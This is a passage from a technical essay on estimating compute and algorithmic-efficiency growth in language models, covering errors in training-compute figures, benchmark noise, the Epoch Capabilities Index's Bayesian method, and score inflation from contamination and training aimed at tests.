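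Ho and colleagues' main estimate of k avoids circular compute estimates because it uses only Meta models with published sizes and datasets. Circular estimates could still affect their values of b for closed models, as well as g, the growth of training compute. The effect on g seems small so far, since Epoch AI reports that adding the 11 estimates did not noticeably change its compute trends.

### Constant, growing and random errors

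If every model's compute figure is wrong by the same factor, the estimates of k and the yearly rise in b don't change, because all the points move sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. Only the level of b changes. For example, if every figure were half the true value, each model's b would be too high by k ln 2, or about 0.12 units.

An error in training-compute estimates that grows over time biases the estimate of efficiency growth. Suppose the compute estimates were accurate in 2023 but only half the true values in 2025. Measured compute growth would then be too low by a factor of √2 a year, and estimated efficiency growth would be too high by the same factor, so an actual rate of 5.3 times a year would appear as 7.5. Overestimates that grow over time would make efficiency growth appear too low. Neither error changes the estimate of effective-compute growth, exp(s / k), as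 long as k comes from model families with accurate compute figures.

Random errors affect k itself. Let x be the logarithm of a model's true compute, and let the recorded value be w = x + e, where e is a random error unrelated to x or to the model's capability. The slope of a regression of capability on recorded compute is the covariance of w and C divided by the variance of w. Because e is unrelated to C, the covariance is the same as it would be without errors, k × Var(x). The variance of w is larger, however, because it includes the errors. The result is

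estimated slope = k × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

Random errors in training-compute estimates flatten the fitted line between compute and benchmark scores, a bias statisticians call regression dilution. The models with the highest recorded compute include some whose figures are too high, and those with the lowest include some whose figures are too low, so the errors spread the data out along the compute axis. Adding more models with errors of the same size makes the estimated slope more precise but does not remove the bias.

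For a Confident estimate, the 90% interval extends 0.48 orders of magnitude in each direction. In a normal distribution, that distance is 1.645 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.29. If the true compute of the models has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the fraction is

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.29²) = 0.75

The errors cut k by a quarter, from 0.168 to 0.126, and effective compute appears to grow 80 times a year instead of 26.

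The next table shows the same calculation for all three grades and for a wider spread of models. The calculation assumes that the true slope is 0.168, frontier scores rise by 0.55 units a year, and actual errors are as large as the grades allow.

| Grade of all figures | Fraction of k left, spread 0.5 | Apparent growth (times a year) | Fraction of k left, spread 1.0 | Apparent growth (times a year) |
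|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.75 | 80 | 0.92 | 35 |
| Likely | 0.40 | about 3,300 | 0.73 | 89 |
| Speculative | 0.23 | over 1 million | 0.55 | 390 |

The results in the lower left are absurd, and no researcher has published anything like them. They show why a regression on poorly documented models with similar amounts of compute can't measure k. The spread of compute across models matters as much as the accuracy of the compute estimates. When that spread has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, Likely estimates distort the estimate of k about as much as Confident ones do when the standard deviation is half as large.

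Dilution is worse when the regression includes the release date, because k is then estimated only from the variation in compute that the date doesn't explain. If the correlation between date and true compute is r, Var(x) in the formula shrinks to Var(x) × (1 − r²), while Var(e) stays the same. With a correlation of 0.8 and a spread in compute of 1 order of magnitude, Confident errors reduce the estimate of k to 81% of its true value, and Likely errors reduce it to 49%. The regression also attributes some of the gains from compute to the date, which further raises the estimate of efficiency growth.

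This could explain part of the low slope, about 0.12, that Ho and colleagues' regression with release dates implies. Under the assumptions just given, the true slope would be about 0.15 with Confident errors and about 0.24 with Likely errors. Estimated effective-compute growth would fall from 98 times a year to 41 with Confident errors and 10 with Likely errors. Their regression without dates, which gave a slope of 0.22, is less sensitive to random errors. Correcting it for Confident errors at the same spread raises the slope only to 0.24 and lowers growth from 12 to 10 times a year.

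One type of random error, called Berkson error, doesn't flatten the line. It arises when analysts know little about a model and give it a typical value for models of its kind. The true values then scatter around the estimates, whereas in regression dilution the estimates scatter around the true values. Berkson error makes k less precise but leaves it correct on average, because it doesn't spread the data out horizontally. Many estimates for closed models probably contain both types of error. If so, correcting them all for dilution would make k too high and estimated effective-compute growth too low.

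### Compute that the totals leave out

Developers increasingly improve models after pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from the main total, and the database's description on DataHub, a data-hosting site, also lists a field for post-training compute. However, developers of closed models rarely publish the information needed to fill it in.

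Leaving out some compute distorts growth estimates only if the missing share changes. If reinforcement learning always used half of a model's total compute, omitting it would understate compute by the same factor each year and leave measured growth unchanged. If its share instead rose from 1% to 50% within one year, the growth factor for recorded compute would be about half the actual one that year. Efficiency growth of 5.3 would appear as 10.5, then return to 5.3 once the share stopped rising, which would look like a temporary speedup in methods even though there was none.

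Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argues that developers were able to scale up reinforcement learning so quickly because they started from a very low base. Using data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he found that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time the model answers questions typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. He expects such increases to become impractical soon. If he is right, the share of training compute missing from estimates will rise for a limited period, and so will the error in estimates of efficiency growth.

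Even if estimates counted all the compute used for reinforcement learning, that compute would not account for all of the resulting gains. Epoch AI lists 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ for the first version of R1, a difference of 6%. At the slope of 6.5 index points that Cunningham and colleagues found, 6% more compute would add about 0.4 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scores 6.7 points higher than V3, which is about half a year of frontier progress. Part of the gain comes from R1's longer reasoning before it answers, which training-compute figures don't include. The rest is mostly a real improvement in methods, and b should include it.

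Training-compute estimates can also omit the compute developers use to generate synthetic data with other models. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the generating model, and training on that token takes six per active parameter of the new model. Generation therefore takes more compute than training if the generating model has more than three times as many active parameters as the new one. If it has ten times as many, the total compute for those tokens is 4.3 times the training compute alone. This ratio is higher if the developer discards much of the output, and lower if several models train on the same data. Ho and colleagues think that many recent models trained on synthetic data, but they could not tell how much of it the models used.

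The estimate for a distilled model also depends on whether it includes the compute used to train the larger model, or teacher. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If OpenAI had distilled a model with GPT-5's compute from GPT-4.5, including the teacher would multiply the total by 6.8. That would lower the model's b by 0.32 units, or slightly more than a year of frontier progress. Assigning all of the teacher's compute to one student overstates that student's share if the teacher has several students or is itself a product. But if the teacher is left out, the estimate covers only what a developer would need if it already had a suitable teacher.

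Ho and colleagues acknowledge that public information often doesn't show which models are distilled. They suggest, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. When they included the known distilled models, their estimate of efficiency growth fell only from about 6 to about 5 times a year. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of undisclosed distillation, which affects both estimates.

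A comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that analyses of pretraining alone underestimate catch-up progress because they miss gains from distillation and post-training. These analyses leave out both the gains and the compute used to achieve them, which makes their estimates of efficiency growth too low. Counting the gains without the compute makes the estimates too high.

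Training compute, by definition, covers only the final training run, so it excludes experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 on this definition, though its total development probably took more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and the essay cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. Comparing final runs measures how efficiently a developer can train a model once it knows what to do, but leaves out the compute it used to find that out.

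### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

The data behind Epoch AI's capabilities index include compute estimates for the following closed models from 2025.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 137.7 |
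| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 144.9 |

The index data have no compute figures for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro or o3. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has Speculative figures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The gap in the index data is wider for 2026, with no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are graded Likely even though they have no figures, so selecting models by grade doesn't guarantee a compute estimate.

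The lack of training-compute data seems to have continued. The entries from November and early December 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* cover chip shipments, data centres, companies' spending on compute and, in one case, tests of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks. None gives an estimate of the training compute of a new frontier model.

The six models in the table can't provide a useful value of k. A straight line through them falls by about 2 index points for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' slope implies a rise of 15. The fall surely doesn't mean that more compute makes models worse. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max scored higher than GPT-4.5 with much less recorded compute because they came later and used different methods. Errors in the compute figures also affect the slope.

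The grades also seem to overstate the random errors in these estimates. For three Likely and three Speculative estimates, they imply a typical error of about 0.77 orders of magnitude. But the six estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.64 orders of magnitude, which should include both the errors and the real differences between models. Six models are too few to confirm that the errors are smaller than the grades imply. Analysts may also have assigned poorly documented models values close to the typical ones, which would produce Berkson error and less dilution than the formula predicts.

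Comparisons between individual closed models are still very uncertain. Ho and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 used about 5 times less compute than Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed similarly. They warned that a careless analysis could read this as efficiency growth of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year. The figures in the table give a ratio of 7.6 instead of 5. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and as large as their grade allows, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.06 to almost 1,000, which is too wide to establish which model used more compute.

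Over longer periods, the same errors have less effect on the yearly rate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 2.4 years apart, and their listed compute differs by a factor of 3.1, or 1.6 per year. With a gain of 1.05 capability units and k = 0.168, efficiency growth is estimated at a factor of about 8 per year. The 90% interval, which accounts only for the error in GPT-5's compute, is 2 to 35.

The estimate of efficiency growth also depends on which model ends the period. Training compute grew 3.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, more than twice the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Dividing the frontier estimate of 26 by these rates gives efficiency growth of about 7 times a year with Grok 4 and 16 with GPT-5. Both are higher than the 5.3 obtained by dividing by 5, the growth rate for the models with the most compute.

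Missing compute figures can also bias the results if they are not missing at random. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and closed developers release fewer models with little training compute. The available figures therefore cover a narrow range, which worsens the effects of both dilution and ordinary scatter. If developers are more likely to reveal details about unusually large training runs, the known cases will also overstate growth in frontier compute and understate growth in efficiency.

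Open models are an imperfect substitute for closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Their compute figures can help estimate k, but because of this lag, a trend in their b is closer to a measure of catch-up progress. Compute data are incomplete even for open models. Epoch AI's index data include compute for Kimi K2.5 but not for its successor, Kimi K2.6.

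To estimate efficiency growth for 2026, researchers have to assume how fast the leading models' training compute grew. The factor of 1.7 from Cunningham and colleagues' slope assumes that training compute grew 5 times a year. If it grew only 2 times a year, the factor would be 4.3. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. These spending totals cannot replace figures for individual training runs, because they also include experiments and serving users, and because newer chips deliver more operations per dollar.

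## Random error and inconsistent settings in benchmark scores

A model's capability score would be uncertain even if analysts knew its training compute exactly, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions and results depend on how the evaluator runs the test.

### Sampling error

GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set that its makers could have written. The score is then an estimate of what the model would get on the whole set. For questions with only right or wrong answers, its standard error is

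√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. A score of 50% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%.

Dividing this error by the rate at which the score rises with capability, α × p × (1 − p), converts it to capability units. With an illustrative steepness α of 4, this rate is 1 at a score of 50%, so an error of 3.6 points becomes 0.036 units. Dividing by k = 0.168 gives 0.21, and exp(0.21) is 1.24. One standard error on a single benchmark therefore corresponds to about 24% more training compute.

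The table gives the results of the same calculation for higher scores. The last column shows how many questions a benchmark would need to measure capability as precisely as 198 questions do at a score of 50%.

| Score | Standard error (points) | Standard error (capability units) | Equivalent compute factor | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.036 | 1.24 | 198 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 309 |
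| 95% | 1.5 | 0.082 | 1.6 | about 1,040 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 5,000 |

As a score approaches 100%, its error in points shrinks but the error in estimated capability grows, because the S-shaped curve flattens and a large gain in capability adds only a few correct answers. Answering 100 questions correctly instead of 99 raises a model's apparent compute by 3%, while answering 197 instead of 196 multiplies it by 2.8. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Ho and colleagues add a penalty for extreme values to their fit to keep such estimates finite. Very low scores are just as uninformative, and guessing makes them even less informative. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 50% probably knows only a third of the answers and guesses the rest. Allowing for guessing raises the first factor in the table from 1.24 to 1.37.

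Measured steepness values lead to results similar to those from the example value of 4. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, lists a steepness of 0.08 per index point for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. With the slope of 6.5 index points that Cunningham and colleagues found, 198 questions at a score of 50% would give factors of 1.31 and 1.11. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why steepness varies. If all the questions are about equally difficult, a benchmark measures capability precisely, but only near that level. A benchmark with questions of more varied difficulty covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

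The standard error formula also assumes that questions are independent, which is often false. The maths test MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages, and a model's results on one problem tend to be similar across languages. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Tripling the error on a 198-question test would raise the factor from 1.24 to 1.9.

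Part of the sampling error cancels when models take the same test. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, all models do worse on it, and the fit assigns the benchmark a higher difficulty instead of lowering its estimates of the models' capabilities. Suppose two models each score about 50% on the same 198 questions. If their results are treated as unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. If the models tend to fail the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.6 points.

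Some of the remaining error comes from randomness in the model's answers. Evaluators can reduce this error by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, and this randomness causes two thirds of the variance. Averaging four answers per question halves the total variance.

### Prompts, tools and attempts

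Evaluators could also make the answers less random by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Miller advises against this because it can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a true/false test, a model's expected score rises from 67% at the normal setting to 75% at a temperature of zero. At a steepness of 4, that rise looks like 1.8 times more training compute.

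The number of attempts has a larger effect. If a model's chances of success on the questions are again spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it scores 50% with one attempt at each question. If it gets four attempts and needs only one success, its score rises to 80%, as if the developer had used about eight times more compute. Scores also depend on the prompts and on the tools a model can use, such as a code interpreter or a web browser.

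Ho and colleagues had consistent settings for only part of their data. Epoch AI ran five of their benchmarks itself and counted only the first attempt. The other results came from outside sources, which generally didn't test every model with the same scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If a model had several results from different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest.

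Taking the highest result favours models that evaluators have tested more often. If four results each have a standard error of 3.6 points and differ only by chance, the highest is on average 3.7 points above the true score, equivalent to about 1.24 times more compute. This bias raises all capability scores by a similar amount if every model has the same number of results, but it makes progress look faster than it is if newer models have more results than older ones.

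Scores often depend heavily on the scaffold, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model scores 60% with a basic scaffold and 80% with one that manages long tasks better. At a steepness of 4, these scores are 0.25 capability units apart, which is equivalent to about 4.3 times more training compute or five months of frontier progress.

Using the same scaffold for every model makes scores easier to compare over time. But a fixed scaffold understates progress if it leaves out features that developers trained newer models to use.

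### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort, the amount of text that a model writes to work through a problem before answering, is related to release date, so differences in it can bias the estimated trend as well as add scatter. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had no such setting, but all the models that raised Ho and colleagues' capability frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. Even recent models were allowed different amounts of effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 for capability with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens, while Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 with only 16,000.

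Training compute excludes the compute used for answering, so the fitted algorithmic quality b includes the whole gain from longer reasoning. If rising reasoning effort adds u units a year to frontier scores, the estimate of effective-compute growth is too high by a factor of exp(u / k). If 0.1 of the measured 0.55 units a year came from greater effort, this factor would be 1.8, and growth would be 15 times a year instead of 26. Testing more models wouldn't reduce the error, because it affects nearly all the newer ones in the same direction.

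Data that Epoch AI published in September 2026 give a rough idea of how much differences in compute per answer can bias growth estimates. OpenAI sells some models in a Pro version that uses more compute for each answer. In June 2025 o3-pro scored only 0.5 index points above o3, but in April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. Pro versions make up 5 of the 13 models on the reasoning-model frontier. A line fitted to all 13 rises by 14.2 points a year. Removing the Pro versions and adding the standard models that would then have set records lowers this to 13.2 points. If each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, estimated effective-compute growth falls from 8.9 to 7.6 times a year. This may remove only part of the bias, because standard models may also have come to use more compute per answer.

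Comparing reasoning models with the last generation of models without long reasoning gives a much larger figure. Epoch AI found that frontier scores rose by 6 points a year for the older models and 14 for reasoning models. On 27 February 2025, the last day that both trends cover, the reasoning line was 8.3 points higher, equivalent to 3.6 times more compute. Part of this gap comes from better methods, because developers had to learn how to train models to reason at length. To separate that part from measurement error, evaluators would have to test old and new models with the same budget for each answer.

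### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in a benchmark push the estimate the other way. If a fraction e of the questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model scores only about 1 − e, and the equation becomes

score = (1 − e) × σ(α × (C − D))

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and its steepness is 4. A model that can solve half the problems scores 45%, which makes its compute look too low by a factor of 1.3. A model that can solve 95% of them scores 85.5%, and its compute looks too low by a factor of 5.7. Because the underestimate is largest for the best models, the trend looks flatter than it is. Fitting a higher difficulty and a lower steepness for the benchmark can partly compensate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks have high error rates and therefore a ceiling below 100%.

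In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A perfect model could have scored above 58% on the earlier version, because a flaw in the wording of a problem need not make its answer wrong. But a ceiling well below 100% could easily have looked like a slowdown in progress. The corrected set for Tier 4, the hardest level, has only 43 problems, so a score of 50% on it has a standard error of 7.6 points.

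A correction can also distort the trend if analysts put old and new scores in one series. If only recent models took the corrected test, the removal of the ceiling would look like a jump in capability. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, so each has its own difficulty. But the two versions share many problems, so listing both gives FrontierMath more weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones is nearly the same as counting it twice. Each version also has separate entries for Tier 4 and the lower tiers, so FrontierMath accounts for 4 of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

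### Error bars for the combined score

Ho and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each capability score by moving it away from its best-fit value until the loss, the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual benchmark scores, had risen by 5%. The resulting error bars show which models' capabilities can be estimated precisely from the data. A model with many scores in the middle of the curve has a short bar, because a small change in its capability score is enough to raise the loss by 5%.

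The error bars mark where the loss has risen by 5%, an arbitrary threshold, so they don't correspond to any probability. Ho and colleagues fitted about 250 parameters to 1,324 scores. In an ordinary least-squares fit of that size, moving one capability by one standard error, with everything else fixed, raises the loss by only about 0.1%. Raising it by 5% takes a move of about seven standard errors. But holding everything else fixed leaves out some of the uncertainty, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the capability estimates of all the models that took it.

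For the September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI recalculated its index on 500 random resamples of the data and took 90% intervals from the spread of the results. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1. At a slope of 6.5 points per e-fold increase in compute, the ends of that interval differ by a factor of 4.2 in compute. GPT-5.5 Pro has an interval of 159.0 to 164.9, a factor of 2.5. Qwen3-Max has the widest interval among recent models. It scores 143.8, with an interval of 140.5 to 157.8, a factor of 14, and about four fifths of the interval lies above the central estimate.

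On 4 November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI published *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It keeps the S-shaped equation but treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The centre of the distribution is the predicted score μ, and its standard deviation is

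2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the noise of benchmark b, equal to the standard deviation at a predicted score of 50%. The method estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark.

Sampling error has the same mathematical form, with σ_b equal to 1 / (2√n), or 0.036 for 198 questions. Epoch AI initially assumes a higher σ_b of about 0.1 for a typical benchmark, though fitting the data can change this value. Sampling alone would produce that much noise on a test with only 25 questions. The higher value allows for other sources of scatter, such as inconsistent settings and models unusually good or bad at one subject.

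*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a benchmark's difficulty, steepness and noise to calculate how precisely one result measures a model. With σ_b = 0.1 and a predicted score of 50%, the standard error would be about 1.9 index points for a single ARC-AGI result and 5 for a single WeirdML result, equivalent to compute factors of 1.3 and 2.2.

To calculate the index, Epoch AI draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties, steepnesses and noise levels, favoring combinations that fit the scores better. A model's score is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each draw includes every model, so the share of draws in which one model ranks above another is the probability that it is more capable, if the assumptions hold. Two overlapping intervals aren't enough to calculate that probability, because the errors of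 models tested on the same benchmarks tend to be correlated.

The new method also treats saturated benchmarks more strictly. A model now needs at least four results between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common scale, so it can't qualify on near-perfect scores alone. Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% to avoid infinite capability estimates.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 in every draw, so neither has an interval, and any error in the distance between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale. This error affects the yearly trend in index points, but it cancels out of effective-compute growth if s and k come from the same draw. It doesn't cancel if an analyst combines a trend from one version of the index with a slope from another. Scores differ between versions: GPT-5.6 Sol had a score of 161.1 in the data of 1 September 2026 and about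 162 in an analysis published two weeks later on Epoch AI's page of Alexander Barry's work. Epoch AI explains that new results can shift the scores of models whose own data haven't changed.

Bayesian intervals can't reveal bias from inconsistent settings. If evaluators give newer models more reasoning effort on every benchmark, those models' scores all rise together, and the method estimates a higher capability for them. The intervals may narrow, because the scores are consistent across benchmarks.

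### How much error remains in the growth rate

Independent errors in benchmark scores mostly average out when a trend is fitted through several frontier models. Ho and colleagues had about seven scores for each model. If each score has the sampling error of a 198-question benchmark on which the model scores 50%, the model's estimated capability has a standard error of 0.013 units. A trend through 12 such models, equally spaced over two and a half years, then has a standard error of 0.005 units a year, which changes the estimate of effective-compute growth by about 3%. If related questions tripled the sampling error, the change would still be about 9%.

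The errors that models share are harder to remove. A straight line fitted to the 13 frontier models in Epoch AI's September data gives a 90% interval of 13.1 to 15.3 points a year, based only on the scatter around the line. Epoch AI also fitted the trend separately in each of its 500 resamples to predict future frontier scores. Beyond the latest data, the lower edge of the 90% band for these predictions rises by 13.0 points a year and the upper edge by 16.8. This suggests a somewhat wider range for the rate, equivalent to effective-compute growth of 7 to 13 times a year at a slope of 6.5 points. In its first test, the trend predicted a score of about 165 for a record-setting model in early September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

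Score errors have a much greater effect on the slope k, because each model family has only a few members. In the September data, the largest LLaMA 3.1 model scores 129.0 and the smallest scores 115.4 (90% interval 104.2 to 121.4). Epoch AI's compute figures for the two models give a slope of 3.9 index points, but the slope ranges from 2.2 to 7.2 across that interval. At a frontier trend of 14 points a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of between 7 and about 600 a year. The range would be narrower if the estimate included the 70-billion-parameter model and accounted for the fact that errors in related models partly cancel. Even so, a few more results for small, old models could reduce the uncertainty more than another test of the latest frontier model.

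## Contamination and training aimed at the tests

Even careful, consistent testing overstates a model's general ability if its training prepared it for the test. The most direct form of preparation is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or close variants of them. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Contamination can be unintentional, because developers train on text from much of the public web, where benchmark questions often end up.

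Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a test without using any of its questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats this as a separate cause of inflated scores. One example is the project described in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks to check for copies and close paraphrases.

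A developer can raise a model's apparent capability without changing the model by selective reporting, which means running many benchmarks and publishing only the best results. If a model's results scatter around its true capability with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, publishing only the better half would raise its apparent capability by about 0.08 units, equivalent to 1.6 times more training compute.

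### Why only a change in inflation matters

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes scores overstate capability and apparent progress diverge from real progress. Apparent progress diverges only if the inflation changes over time, because raising every model's capability score by the same amount leaves the trend unchanged.

Score inflation that grows by d units a year adds d to the measured frontier trend. As with rising reasoning effort, this makes the estimate of effective-compute growth too high by a factor of exp(d / k). Inflated scores don't change training compute, so the whole error is in the estimate of efficiency growth. The table shows the true rates for a measured trend of 0.55 units a year, k = 0.168 and training compute that grows fivefold a year.

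| Yearly growth of inflation, d | Overestimate, exp(d / k) | True effective-compute growth (times a year) | True efficiency growth (times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26 | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | 1.13 | 23 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 8 | 1.6 |

Inflation on a single benchmark tends to grow over time, because only models released after the benchmark can have trained on its questions. But evaluators keep adding new benchmarks. If the typical age of the benchmarks in use and the speed at which their questions leak stay the same, average inflation stays roughly constant and d is close to zero. The estimated growth rate is biased upwards if questions leak faster, developers practise more for each test, or evaluators keep using old benchmarks for longer.

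Combining benchmarks also reduces the effect of an inflated score on any one of them. With seven equally weighted scores per model, an inflation of 0.7 units on one benchmark raises the model's capability score by only about 0.1.

Contamination can also lower the estimate by inflating the slope k. If larger models memorise leaked questions better than smaller ones in the same family, the family's measured slope is too steep. If the true slope were 0.148 instead of 0.168, effective compute would grow 41-fold a year instead of 26-fold.

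### Giving old and new models the same practice

The clearest evidence that training for the tests has increased over time comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. They split the models at November 2023, because from about that time developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions or question-and-answer text to pretraining. They then fitted the equation

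A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Models start to beat guessing when log C exceeds c, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

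Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal, some of them from guessing level, while newer ones gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar material.

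With the illustrative steepness of 4 and a starting score of 50%, the original advantages are equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much training compute on MMLU and 3.3 times as much on GSM8K. If the two groups of models were a year apart on average, d would be 0.07 on MMLU and 0.20 on GSM8K.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the gap. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which of several answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage in this format. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The researchers also created a similar gap among older models by giving practice to only some of them.

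After the adjustment, the best accuracy available at each level of compute had still improved, but only by about a sixth as much on MMLU and a fifth as much on GSM8K as before the adjustment. Many newer models were also smaller than the best size for their training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. They still matched older models, which suggests some progress in methods that a comparison at equal training compute doesn't show.

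Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first released the study in July 2024, so it covers no reasoning models and no models above 70 billion parameters. Later work also suggests that models differ in how much they have practised test tasks, as well as in ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to make models equally familiar with a task without a set of training examples. GSM8K and another maths benchmark ranked the same models differently under ordinary testing, but the rankings agreed much better after this adjustment. This result is not evidence that practice increases every year.

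In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of open-weight models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, for four periods ending in March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. If score inflation had been growing fast, more models should have exceeded the limit, unless methods got worse at the same time. On hard maths problems the limit kept rising, which could reflect better methods, more training aimed at such problems, or both. A separate check of frontier models found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated scores on AIME 2025, a maths competition.

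However, the periods were short, and the later ones lasted only three months each. If d were 0.1 and the steepness were 4, inflation would add at most 2.5 points to a benchmark score in three months, which this check could easily miss.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures this gain in compute, using more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The pretraining documents were chosen to resemble the benchmarks' training questions, with the test questions removed. Strong existing methods of selecting data would have needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute to match the results. At k = 0.168, that is a gain of 0.10 to 0.17 capability units. If frontier developers had adopted such a method gradually over three years, it would have multiplied measured efficiency growth by 1.2 to 1.4 in each of those years and had no effect on growth afterwards.

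### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

Ho and colleagues tested their own data for this kind of inflation. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had published a result on it. They estimated capabilities separately from nine optimized-for benchmarks and from ten others. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that both groups were similarly difficult.

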